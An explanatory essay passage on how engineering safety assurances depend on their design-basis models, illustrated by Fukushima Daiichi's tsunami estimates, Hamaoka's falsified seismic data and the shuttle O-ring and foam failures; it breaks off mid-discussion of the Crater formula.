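# Engineering assurances that failed when reality exceeded the design basis

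## What an engineering assurance promises

An engineering assurance is a claim, backed by analysis or tests, that a system will stay safe under stated conditions. Regulators license nuclear plants and aviation authorities certify aircraft based on such claims, and people buy houses behind a levee because someone has calculated how high the river is likely to rise. Banks make similar claims about how much a portfolio could lose. Nobody can test a finished reactor or levee against everything that may happen to it in fifty years, so engineers model the conditions it could face, show that it would survive every condition in the model, and use that result to justify going ahead.

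The claim is therefore that the system is safe if the world stays within model M. Besides equations, M includes the loads the designers expected, the failures they considered, the strength they assumed for the steel, and often many assumptions about how people will operate and maintain the system. A model-relative guarantee is proved or calculated within such a model and holds in the world only as far as the model does.

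### Two things to believe

Anyone who relies on the guarantee has to believe both that the result follows inside M and that M fits the world, and evidence for one does little to support the other. For example, someone putting up a bookshelf might look up the strength of the brackets and screws, add up the weight of the books and find that the shelf will hold. A friend can check the sum in a minute, but the sum assumes a brick wall. If the wall is plasterboard, the shelf will fall, and someone would have to knock on the wall, not recheck the figures, to find that out.

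Engineers verify a simulation by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American power reactors, would allow plant operators to change some of their safety-analysis methods without asking first, provided that the NRC has approved their programme for verifying and validating models and quantifying the uncertainty. The NRC also notes in the proposal that advanced reactors often lack extensive experimental data at the time of the first licence application. The model of a new type of reactor may therefore be well verified before much validation has been done.

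A model's tested range is the range of inputs over which somebody has made that comparison. People also use models outside it. A kitchen scale that its maker checked with weights up to two kilograms will still display a number under a four-kilogram load.

When the calculated probability of an accident is very small, the actual risk can depend mostly on whether the model is right. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of an accident at one in a million a year. A reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously wrong, and that if it is, the chance of an accident is 1% a year. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000 a year. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so improving the design until the calculated chance fell to one in a billion would barely reduce it.

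### Where the design basis comes from

The design basis is the set of events, loads and conditions that designers built a system to withstand and have shown it can withstand. The term has legal force in American nuclear licensing, where an applicant for a construction permit must state the plant's design bases. The minimum standards underlying them are in the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor. The Atomic Energy Commission published a first version in July 1967 and reduced it to 55 criteria after comments. The adopted text, which GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety* reproduces, dates from 1971.

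Criterion 2 requires structures and equipment important to safety to keep working through natural phenomena such as earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, floods, tsunamis and seiches (standing waves in an enclosed body of water). The designer starts from the most severe earthquake or flood "historically reported" for the site and the surrounding area, then adds "sufficient margin for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the records. The design must also combine the effects of the natural event with those of appropriate normal and accident conditions in the plant, and reflect the importance of the safety function. Criterion 2 specifies no numbers or probabilities, so two competent engineers with the same records could choose different flood heights and both comply.

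The Commission called the criteria incomplete and listed matters for which it had not yet settled requirements. One was the possibility that redundant parts of a protection system could fail together for a systematic reason. Engineers now call this common-cause failure, and a spare doesn't help because the same cause disables it too. The Commission wrote that applicants still had to consider these matters, whether or not a criterion covered them.

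The legal definition of "design bases" covers the function a piece of equipment must perform and the values that bound its design. *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000), from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, applies this definition to emergency diesel generators. Their function is to start automatically and power the emergency equipment when the grid supply fails. The bounding values include a minimum power rating and enough fuel for a set number of days, with figures specific to each plant. If the grid stays down for longer than the fuel lasts and no delivery arrives, the plant is outside its design basis even though every generator has worked perfectly.

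An event or condition outside the design basis is an exceedance. The nuclear term is "beyond design basis". The NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies it to accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because the sequences were judged "to be too unlikely". *Methods/Beyond Design Basis*, from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, also includes events more severe than those in the design. The term reflects a judgment about an event's likelihood or size and does not mean that the event cannot happen.

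Newer rules still limit the assurance to hazards within the design basis. Part 53, an optional licensing route that the NRC published as a final rule in March 2026, replaces the old criteria with safety objectives that fit any reactor technology, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. But eCFR's *Protection against external hazards* requires safety-related equipment to withstand hazards such as floods, earthquakes and nearby dams only "up to the design-basis external hazard levels".

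Regulators have moved the boundary before. The original designs did not have to account for station blackout, the loss of all alternating current at a plant, but the NRC added requirements for it after operating experience had shown the risk. The July 2026 proposal would for the first time write general definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" into the main licensing rules, with draft guidance that sorts events largely by how often they are likely to begin. The NRC argues that the traditional list suits large water-cooled reactors but fits other designs badly, and that its rules should concentrate on credible risks. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, on stripping out "unnecessary conservatism". The station blackout requirements would stay, but the NRC acknowledges that some events not named in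 any regulation could be dropped from consideration as non-credible. That is reasonable if the frequency estimates are good, but a poor estimate could exclude an event that should be analysed. As of September 1, 2026, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave February 26, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

### Margin and calculated risk

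Margin is the difference between what a system is designed to withstand and what it can actually withstand. A shelf rated for 20 kilograms that breaks at 60 has a margin of 40 kilograms. Many exceedances of the design basis do no harm because the system has margin. Margin is hard to measure because finding the true breaking point usually requires testing something until it breaks. Criterion 2 uses the word differently, for an allowance added to the historical record, which raises the design basis itself.

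A design basis sets a limit, and engineers check whether the system holds up to it. A probabilistic risk assessment instead calculates accident probability from the probabilities of initiating events and component failures. Suppose a plant loses its grid supply once in twenty years on average, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start once in fifty attempts. If the generators fail independently, both fail once in 2,500 attempts, and the plant loses all power about once in 50,000 years. Then a second analyst notices that the generators share a fuel supply, and that contaminated fuel would stop both of them in one grid failure out of a hundred. Adding this cause to the same calculation changes the estimate to about once in 1,900 years, although the generators themselves haven't changed.

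For American reactors, such an assessment usually gives the expected frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC proposes to let operators use these figures as evidence that a change to a plant adds no more than a minimal risk. It describes the calculation as a supplement to the fixed design rules, which would remain in place. That caution seems right, because omitting a single cause can change the result greatly.

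### Three ways of leaving the model

A quantity can turn out larger than the designers assumed. For example, a builder sizes a roof gutter for the heaviest rain in the local records, then a heavier storm arrives and water runs down the wall. The builder knew that rain would fall and what it would do to the gutter, but underestimated how heavy it could be.

Sometimes the analysis leaves out a failure mechanism, and a margin against one mechanism may give no protection against another. Suppose the maker of a chest of drawers checks that each drawer can carry a full load of clothes without bending too far. A small child then pulls all the drawers open and climbs them, and the chest tips over. Stronger drawers would not have helped, because the maker had not analysed tipping.

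An assurance can also fail because conditions change after approval. For example, an inspector correctly passes a gas heater in a room with an air vent. The next winter, the owner tapes over the vent to stop a draught, and carbon monoxide builds up. The certificate still identifies the right heater, but the inspector approved it for a room with an open vent.

The main reason to distinguish these cases is that their remedies differ. A larger gutter handles more rain. Someone has to realize the chest could tip before anyone will think of fixing it to the wall, and the heater has to be inspected again whenever the room changes. Real failures often combine these cases. For example, if new roads and car parks upstream send more water into a river, the people behind the levee face a larger flood than the designers assumed, but the cause is a change made after the levee was approved.

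### Bad luck or a bad model

An exceedance can happen even when the model is right. A levee built to hold the 1-in-100-year flood is designed for a flood that has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. If the years are independent and that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one exceedance in thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Across a hundred such levees on unconnected rivers, about 26 should meet a flood above their design level within thirty years, even if every calculation was correct.

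How much one flood should change a reviewer's mind depends on the alternative. Suppose the alternative is that the flood study was badly off and the true chance of such a flood is 1 in 20 a year.

| Exceedances in 30 years | If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year | If the true chance is 1 in 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 21% |
| Exactly one | 22% | 34% |
| Two or more | 4% | 45% |

A reviewer who began with a 10% suspicion of the flood study should raise it to about 14% after exactly one exceedance in the thirty years, and to about 58% after two or more. Thirty years with no exceedance are only moderate evidence in the study's favour, since that would happen about one time in five even if the study is the bad one.

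Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for a failure when the claimed probability is very small. If the designers had promised protection against the 1-in-10,000-year flood and were right, the chance of a larger flood within thirty years would be 0.3%. Someone who began with the same 10% suspicion that the true figure was 1 in 100 per year should raise it to about 91% after a single such flood.

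Counting floods is also a slower way to learn than examining how a levee failed. If the levee gave way with the water still below its design level, bad luck doesn't explain the failure, because the assurance covered that water level. Either the builder departed from the design or the analysis missed a mechanism, such as water seeping through the soil underneath. If the water came over the top, the investigator needs to check whether the flood study had the right rainfall, river and land use in it. A levee can perform exactly as its designers said and still leave a town under water, because they promised protection only up to the design level.

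### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to judge an assurance can work through these questions in order.

1. How did the designers choose the design event?
2. Are people using the model inside its tested range?
3. Is a load or motion missing from the analysis?
4. Can an estimate of correlation, the tendency of things to fail together, carry the result?
5. Does the risk figure rest on data from a quiet period?
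6. Do operating conditions still match the certificate?
7. Is something searching for the gap between model and world, as an attacker would?
8. Does the proof cover the system as it runs, or only a description of it?
9. Have stated probabilities matched the record?
10. What happens just past the design limit: does safety decline gradually, or is there a cliff edge, where a little more load causes a large loss of safety?

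Some proposed safety guarantees for AI, called guaranteed-safe AI, are conditional in the same way, because the proof that a system is safe would hold relative to a mathematical model of the world.

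## How was the design event chosen? The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, and the three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. It disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, cooling failed, and the fuel in all three reactors melted. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed it for a tsunami less than half as high.

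Engineers set the design height three times between 1966 and 2009. Their calculations became much more elaborate, but the result always depended on which past earthquakes they included.

### Design heights from 1966 to 2011

The first design event for Fukushima Daiichi was a distant earthquake, which struck Chile in 1960, six years before TEPCO ordered the plant. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, the first design height of 3.122 m was the local height of the resulting tsunami, measured at or close to Fukushima. They point out that even today nobody could estimate a flood height accurately to the nearest millimetre.

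The design tsunami height of about 3 m mattered because TEPCO was also deciding how high to build. The site was a coastal bluff about 30 m above the sea. TEPCO cut it down to 10 m for the first four reactors, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and put the buildings closer to bedrock. Ground at 10 m would have seemed more than high enough for a tsunami of that height.

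TEPCO next revised its tsunami height estimate in 2002, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a chronology published after the accident. It applied a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) and obtained 5.4 to 5.7 m. It raised pumps, wrote new procedures and made buildings more watertight. In 2009 it repeated the calculation with newer seabed and tide data and obtained 5.4 to 6.1 m.

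Between those two dates, in 2008, TEPCO ran trial calculations with larger earthquakes and got much higher water. It did not adopt the results.

| Year | Height above the local reference sea level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.122 m | Measured height of the 1960 Chilean tsunami |
| 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m | JSCE method |
| 2008 (trial) | 8.4–10.2 m | A large earthquake near the ocean trench off Fukushima |
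| 2008 (trial) | 8.7–9.2 m | A reconstruction of the tsunami of the year 869 |
| 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data |
| 2011 (actual) | About 13 m, or more than 14 m | The tsunami itself |

The heights in two of these rows depend on location, because water that reaches one level at the shoreline can pile up higher against a slope or a building. For the 2011 tsunami at the plant, Synolakis and Kânoğlu give 13 m, whereas Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives more than 14 m. For the first trial calculation of 2008, the figures of 8.4 to 10.2 m are for the water at the shore. Accounts of the accident often quote 15.7 m from the same calculation, which was the highest level that TEPCO calculated on the ground at the southern side of the site. On either measure, the calculated water level was at or above the ground on which the first four reactors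 stood.

### How the JSCE method works

Japan's nuclear safety guideline required designers to consider tsunamis but did not specify how. Design tsunamis had been worked out separately for each plant, mainly from the largest tsunami in the local records. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) provided a common procedure. It covers tsunamis caused by earthquakes and excludes those caused by volcanoes and meteorites as too infrequent.

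The engineer first uses the historical record to identify which past tsunamis most affected the site and how high the water reached along the coast. The engineer then looks for a fault model that reproduces those heights. A fault model represents the earthquake as a flat rectangle inside the Earth, with a given length, width, depth and tilt, along which the rock on one side slips past the rock on the other. The slip moves the seabed, which lifts the water, and a computer simulates the wave as it travels to the shore. JSCE accepts the model if the recorded heights are on average within 5% of the calculated ones and the scatter is not too large.

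The size of the earthquake follows from the rectangle. Its seismic moment M₀ is

M₀ = μ × L × W × D

where μ is the stiffness of the rock, L and W are the length and width of the rectangle, and D is the slip. The moment magnitude Mw then comes from log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1, with M₀ in newton-metres. An increase of 0.1 in magnitude means about 1.4 times the moment, and an increase of 1 means about 32 times.

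JSCE then divides the sea into source regions, eight of them off the Pacific coast of north-eastern Japan, and gives each one a standard fault model with a maximum magnitude at least as large as the biggest historical event there. For each relevant region, the engineer runs the standard model many times, changing the rectangle's position within the region, its tilt, orientation and depth, and the direction of slip. JSCE calls this a parametric study. The run that produces the highest water at the plant becomes the design tsunami, and the engineer adds the average high tide.

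Finally, the engineer checks that the design tsunami is higher than every historical tsunami at the site, and that the whole set of runs exceeds the recorded heights nearby. JSCE reported that the method produced design tsunamis twice as high as the historical ones on average. Fukushima Daiichi was close to that average, with a design height of 5.7 m, about 1.8 times the historical height of 3.122 m.

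Choosing the worst of many runs and ending up at double the historical height sounds conservative, and within each region it was.

### Why more runs could not help

The earthquake that governed the height at Fukushima Daiichi was one off Shioyazaki, a cape on the Fukushima coast. JSCE lists an earthquake of 1938 for that region and gives it a maximum magnitude of 7.9. Further north, off the Sanriku coast, the list has the earthquake of 1896, whose tsunami killed 22,000 people. The two standard models differ greatly:

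| | 1938 | 1896 |
|---|---|---|
| Length × width | 100 × 60 km | 210 × 50 km |
| Slip | 2.3 m | 9.7 m |
| Seismic moment | 6.9 × 10²⁰ N·m | 35.6 × 10²⁰ N·m |
| Magnitude of the model | 7.8 | 8.3 |

The 1896 earthquake had about five times the seismic moment and four times the slip of the 1938 earthquake. An engineer at Fukushima Daiichi could include the 1896 earthquake, but only in its own region, well to the north. The method required the engineer to assume only an earthquake similar to the 1938 one off Fukushima itself.

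The parametric study does not show how much larger than the largest known earthquake the next one could be, because it does not vary magnitude. The parameters that JSCE lists for variation are position, depth, compass direction, tilt and direction of slip. JSCE explained that the study would cover uncertainty about magnitude indirectly. But the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 had about 45 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 7.9 earthquake, and varying the listed parameters cannot make up that difference.

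The final check could not reveal the problem either, because it compares the design tsunami with the same historical record used to choose the tsunami sources. If a region has no large tsunami on record, it gets a small source, and the resulting design tsunami easily passes the check.

The result depended on JSCE's assumption that, along the Pacific plate boundary, where earthquakes recur, "the assumed largest earthquake/tsunami in each tsunami source region would have already occurred." JSCE had a reason to assume this, since Japan has unusually long records and several parts of the trench have produced similar earthquakes more than once. It also allowed magnitudes greater than the historical maximum, so the method permitted a larger source off Fukushima, but it gave nobody a reason to put one there. The owner of the Onagawa plant, up the coast, used the same method with earthquakes of magnitude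 8.3 and 8.6 and calculated a tsunami height of 13.6 m.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu also criticise the grid in TEPCO's last tsunami study before the accident, presented in November 2010. It had 20 m cells near the shore, which they consider too coarse to resolve the plant's small harbour. They may well be right, but a finer grid would only have made the calculated height more exact, and the study would still have modelled the wrong earthquake.

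### The warnings and TEPCO's answers

In July 2002, five months after JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion released a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the same coast. Unlike JSCE, it treated the strip of seabed next to the trench, from northern Sanriku down to Boso near Tokyo, as one zone. If that was right, an earthquake like the one in 1896 could also happen off Fukushima.

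TEPCO answered that no tsunami had occurred along that part of the trench before, so there was no source model to calculate with, and that JSCE would consider the matter in its work on probabilistic methods. The lack of a recorded tsunami was weak evidence that the danger didn't exist, because the record was short. Apart from the event of 869, the earliest earthquake in Synolakis and Kânoğlu's table for the region dates from 1605, so the record covers about four centuries. If a large trench earthquake happens off Fukushima once in a thousand years on average, the chance of seeing none in 400 years is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%.

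TEPCO finally did the calculation in 2008, also despite the missing source model, and obtained the 8.4 to 10.2 m in the table above. It then asked JSCE to review the source models and the assessment method.

Probabilistic analysis was a more promising way to handle the disagreement. Under the 2002 method, analysts either include an earthquake source or leave it out. A probabilistic analysis calculates how likely the water is to exceed each height in a year, and an analyst who doubts a source can include it at a reduced weight. For example, an analyst might give the government's evaluation only a one-in-four chance of being right, and think that it implied a large earthquake off Fukushima once in a thousand years. The analyst would still have to include such an earthquake at one in 4,000 a year, which is far from negligible for a nuclear plant. TEPCO presented a trial analysis of this kind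 at an engineering conference in July 2006, but described the method as still under development, and the design height did not change.

The Jogan tsunami of July 869 flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a 1974 Soviet catalogue that put the earthquake at about magnitude 8.6, gave the tsunami one of its highest intensity ratings for Japan, and referred to 19 earlier studies, the oldest from 1868. JSCE's list of source regions does not include the Jogan earthquake.

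Nobody measured the height of the 869 tsunami, but tsunamis leave layers of sand inland that geologists can find and date. The sand shows roughly the minimum distance the water travelled inland. A modeller can simulate tsunamis from different faults until one floods the land as far as the sand. In 2008 TEPCO received a draft paper that used this approach from Kenji Satake, a seismologist who had also sat on the JSCE committee behind the 2002 method. TEPCO's trial calculation with his fault model gave a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 m.

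TEPCO responded by seeking more evidence. Satake's final paper, in April 2009, concluded that determining the tsunami's source would require further surveys, so TEPCO referred the tsunami to JSCE and conducted its own survey for sand deposits from November 2009 to March 2010. In January 2011, TEPCO submitted a paper reporting that it had found no Jogan sediment in southern Fukushima Prefecture.

A survey like this can find evidence of a tsunami, but a lack of deposits is only weak evidence that none occurred. Synolakis and Kânoğlu mention another account, in which the survey did find deposits north of the plant, at elevations of 0.5 m and 4 m. They also repeat an objection from a Japanese seismologist on the investigation committee, who said nobody should have expected to find sand at the plant site because there had been a high cliff there. TEPCO had since cut that cliff down to 10 m. A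 large tsunami in 869 could therefore have left no deposits at the site, even though a similar one would now flood it.

The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew about the Jogan earthquake by June 2009, when a member of its working group raised it while discussing TEPCO's interim safety report. That report had left tsunamis for the final report. The following month NISA asked for an appropriate response as the research progressed but did not set a tsunami height. TEPCO's chronology ends with a briefing to NISA in March 2011, after the sand survey. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, NISA did not even learn of the 6.1 m figure until March 7, four days before the tsunami.

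### Could TEPCO have foreseen it?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu think the accident was preventable. Besides the Japanese evidence, they point to work by the seismologist Ando, who had argued that successive earthquakes on the same plate boundary vary in size, so the last large one may not be the largest possible. On that basis, they say the design earthquake should have been at least magnitude 8.2. They also cite 2002 guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which recommended looking at hazards within 150 km of a plant. They ask why engineers routinely multiplied the design ground motion by a safety factor of 1.5 but had no comparable factor for flooding, where the uncertainty is much greater.

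TEPCO argues that it followed the relevant profession's published standard, referred new claims to the people who maintained that standard, and paid for a survey when the science was unsettled. This argument has some merit. The company did not invent the source list, and a reviewer checking whether it had applied the JSCE method correctly would probably have been satisfied. TEPCO can also point out that the 2011 earthquake, which ruptured an area about 500 km long and 200 km wide, was far larger than the ones in the warnings.

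JSCE has since conceded much of the criticism. In *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016*, it explained that it had used the largest recorded tsunami as a benchmark because the techniques were still developing, and had assumed that users would add new knowledge as it arrived. The lessons it listed were that both the design height and the preparations for a tsunami above it were insufficient. The 2016 edition adds probabilistic analysis and tsunamis with causes other than earthquakes. The assumption about new knowledge seems to me the most instructive part, because JSCE expected the plant owners to update the sources while TEPCO was waiting for JSCE to do it.

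Japanese courts have disagreed. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held, by three votes to one, that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a seawall built to the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which was much larger. A month later the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. It considered the government's evaluation reliable enough to require action, and thought that watertight doors and rooms could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, finding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges.

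These courts were answering different legal questions, and a criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a damages claim. But much of the disagreement is about what TEPCO had to foresee. Nobody using the 2008 papers would have predicted a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. It was much easier to predict that seawater might reach the reactor buildings, and TEPCO's own calculation had already shown this. The evidence probably did not oblige TEPCO to shut the plant down in 2008, but it was strong enough to justify cheaper precautions, such as protecting some of the emergency power supply from water, while the experts argued about the source.

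### Hamaoka and the choice of which result to show

After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) and tightened its rules. A scandal at the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, shows that an applicant could still steer the choice of design event. Hamaoka lies in the expected source area of a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and its reactors have been shut down since 2011. Chubu Electric Power, which owns the plant, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of them.

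The design event here was the strongest ground motion that the plant must withstand. The NRA accepted Chubu's estimate in September 2023. The Straits Times' *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* puts the estimate at 1,200 gal, about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity.

Part of the estimate came from simulated earthquakes. Even with the fault fixed, a simulation contains random details, so each run gives a somewhat different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves, averaged them, and took the wave closest to the average as representative. *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026) describes what Chubu later reported doing. Sometimes Chubu generated sets of 20 until one produced a representative wave that it liked. In other cases it chose the wave first and then found 19 others that made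 it the closest to the average.

Suppose, for example, that peak shaking varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20%. The average of 20 unselected runs would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5%. A company that generates ten sets of 20 and keeps the lowest can expect an average about 7% too low. It can get a lower result by choosing the wave first. About one run in six falls at least 20% below the true average, and the company can take one of those and discard strong waves until the other 19 are consistent with it. In both cases the reviewer sees 20 waves and a correctly calculated average.

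Kamisawa, who writes for a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, traces the second practice to a meeting in May 2018. The NRA had asked Chubu to make the more severe assumption that a fault near the plant could rupture to within 5 km of the surface instead of 8 km. He guesses that Chubu wanted to keep the result from going far above 1,200 gal. Whatever its motive, the company could undo some of the effect of the harsher assumption by selecting among the results.

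Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. According to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), the committee found that the falsification had begun by about 2012 and that staff felt under pressure from senior management over delays to the restart. Senior management dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021. The NRA began investigating only after a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025, about 17 months after it had accepted the estimate. Its secretariat later found that the fraud had continued after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

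Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw both applications. On December 1, the Chinese-language report *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (Zhang, 2026) cited Japanese media as saying that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of four categories, with a penalty expected by the end of the year.

Anyone could have challenged Fukushima Daiichi's source list, because it was public. The decisive choice at Hamaoka was hidden, and a reviewer could have found it only by asking for the discarded runs or generating a new set of waves. In The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026), Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineering professor, suggests that the work was so specialised that others inside the company could not check it.

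### What a reviewer could have asked in 2008

By the end of 2008 TEPCO had the JSCE method, the government's evaluation, its own probabilistic trial, Satake's draft and both sets of trial calculations. A reviewer with this material could have asked the following questions without any new science.

- Which earthquake sets the design height, and what rules out a larger one in the same place? The answer to the first part was an earthquake like that of 1938. The answer to the second was that no larger one was on record.
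- How long is the record, and how likely would it be to look the same if larger earthquakes did happen there?
- Which known tsunamis are missing from the source list? The 869 tsunami had been in an international catalogue for 34 years.
- How high is the water if the 1896 earthquake happens off Fukushima? TEPCO had calculated this and got up to 10.2 m at the shore.
- What is at that height? The ground around the first four reactors was at 10 m, and there were emergency generators in the basements.
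- If JSCE needs several years to decide whether the larger earthquakes are credible, what will protect the plant until then?

The last question was the most urgent because answering it did not require settling the dispute about the source. According to TEPCO's chronology, both the government's evaluation and the Jogan tsunami were still under consideration in March 2011.

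## Is the model used inside its tested range? Shuttle O-rings and foam

TEPCO's engineers calculated the tsunami carefully, but from the wrong earthquake. Space shuttle engineers twice knew which event they had to judge, but no flight or test had covered it. In 1986 it was a launch in freezing weather, colder than any in which the booster seals had flown. In 2003 it was a block of foam hitting the wing, larger than any that had been fired at a wing. Managers went ahead both times, and seven astronauts died in each accident.

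### How the booster joint sealed

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle for the first two minutes of flight. Each was a steel tube about 3.7 m across. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, shipped it in sections, and workers at the Kennedy Space Center stacked them. At each joint, the lower rim of one section slid into a U-shaped slot in the rim of the section below, and steel pins held them together. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 mm thick, circled the booster in grooves at each joint, one above the other, to keep the hot gas in.

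At ignition, the pressure inside the booster rose to its full value in just over half a second. The steel walls bulged, which bent the joint and slightly widened the gap that the O-rings had to fill. The squeezed rubber had to spring back as the metal moved, while the gas pushed it into the gap. If the rubber moved too slowly, hot gas got past and burned it.

Cold rubber springs back slowly. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, reported in 1986 that a compressed O-ring at 75°F (24°C) was five times as responsive in regaining its shape as one at 30°F (−1°C). Thiokol had seen the effect in a 1985 bench test, when it squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the rubber kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

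The secondary O-ring was supposed to hold if the primary one failed. But it was made of the same rubber and was just as cold, and the bending of the joint widened its gap too. This was a common-cause failure. NASA had recognised part of the problem by the end of 1982, when it stopped classifying the joint as redundant because the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent.

### The argument before Challenger's launch

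On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C) when Challenger lifted off the next morning. The coldest earlier flight, a year before, had launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past the primary O-ring in two joints. On a conference call with NASA, the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

The engineers could not say at what temperature the joint would fail. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that they were proposing a new launch rule on the night before a launch. The participants also knew that gas had leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy had a point about the evidence, because 53°F was the temperature of the coldest flight so far, not a measured limit. Four ground firings with joints at 47 to 52°F had shown no leak. But even the coldest of those firings was 18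 degrees warmer than the forecast.

Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. In their written rationale, they said that the temperature data were inconclusive, that an O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as it had on the worst cold flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary one did not. The engineers were worried that a cold ring would move into place too slowly. The margin against erosion did not address that worry, and the secondary ring would be just as cold as the primary one.

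Smoke came out of a joint in the right booster within a second of ignition. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### Flights with damage and flights without

The Rogers Commission found that managers had looked for a temperature effect only among the flights that had O-ring damage. There were seven of these, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. On that list damage seems to occur at any temperature, and the warmest flight had as many damaged rings as the coldest. The flights without damage change the picture. These are all 23 flights from which NASA had recovered the boosters:

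| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–76°F | 6 | 1 |
| 78–81°F | 3 | 0 |

If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights were distributed at random among the 23, there would be about a 0.4% chance that the four coldest flights were all damaged.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what the engineers could have predicted from these flights. They used logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve to the probability that something happens. Each flight had six primary O-rings in joints of this type. If p is the probability that one of them suffers damage and T is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted curve is

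ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

Each 10°F drop multiplies the odds of damage by about 3.2. The curve gives each ring a 5% probability of damage at 70°F and 26% at 53°F. At 31°F, the temperature assumed for the Challenger launch, the probability is 82%, or about five damaged rings out of six.

That last figure is very uncertain. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the same 23 flights, runs from about 16% to 99%. The interval also assumes that the curve keeps its shape for 22 degrees below the coldest flight, which no flight data could confirm. Still, the bottom of the interval is about three times the estimate for a flight at 70°F.

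A damaged ring does not necessarily destroy the shuttle. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley combined the curve with estimates for the later steps of a joint failure and got at least a 13% chance of catastrophe at 31°F. NASA managers had been quoting odds of about 1 in 100,000. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have cut the estimate to about 2%. The analysis was done with hindsight, and the 13% depends on several estimates from few data. But the case for waiting didn't require a precise figure, because someone with the full table in January 1986 could see that damage became more common as the joints got colder and that no shuttle had flown anywhere near 29°F.

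### The Crater formula and Columbia's foam

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's fuel tank. On January 16, 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a large piece broke off and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and had about two weeks to judge the damage before the shuttle was due to land.

The design basis did not include a foam strike like the one that damaged Columbia's wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the requirements prohibited the tank from shedding dangerous debris, so the wing's heat protection had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds. A 1.67-pound block of foam moving at 700 feet per second has about 13,000 foot-pounds of energy, roughly two million times that limit.

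Analysts at Boeing turned to a formula called Crater. Engineers had developed the original version in 1966 for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft, and later adapted it to the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. It gives the depth p to which a piece of debris penetrates a tile:

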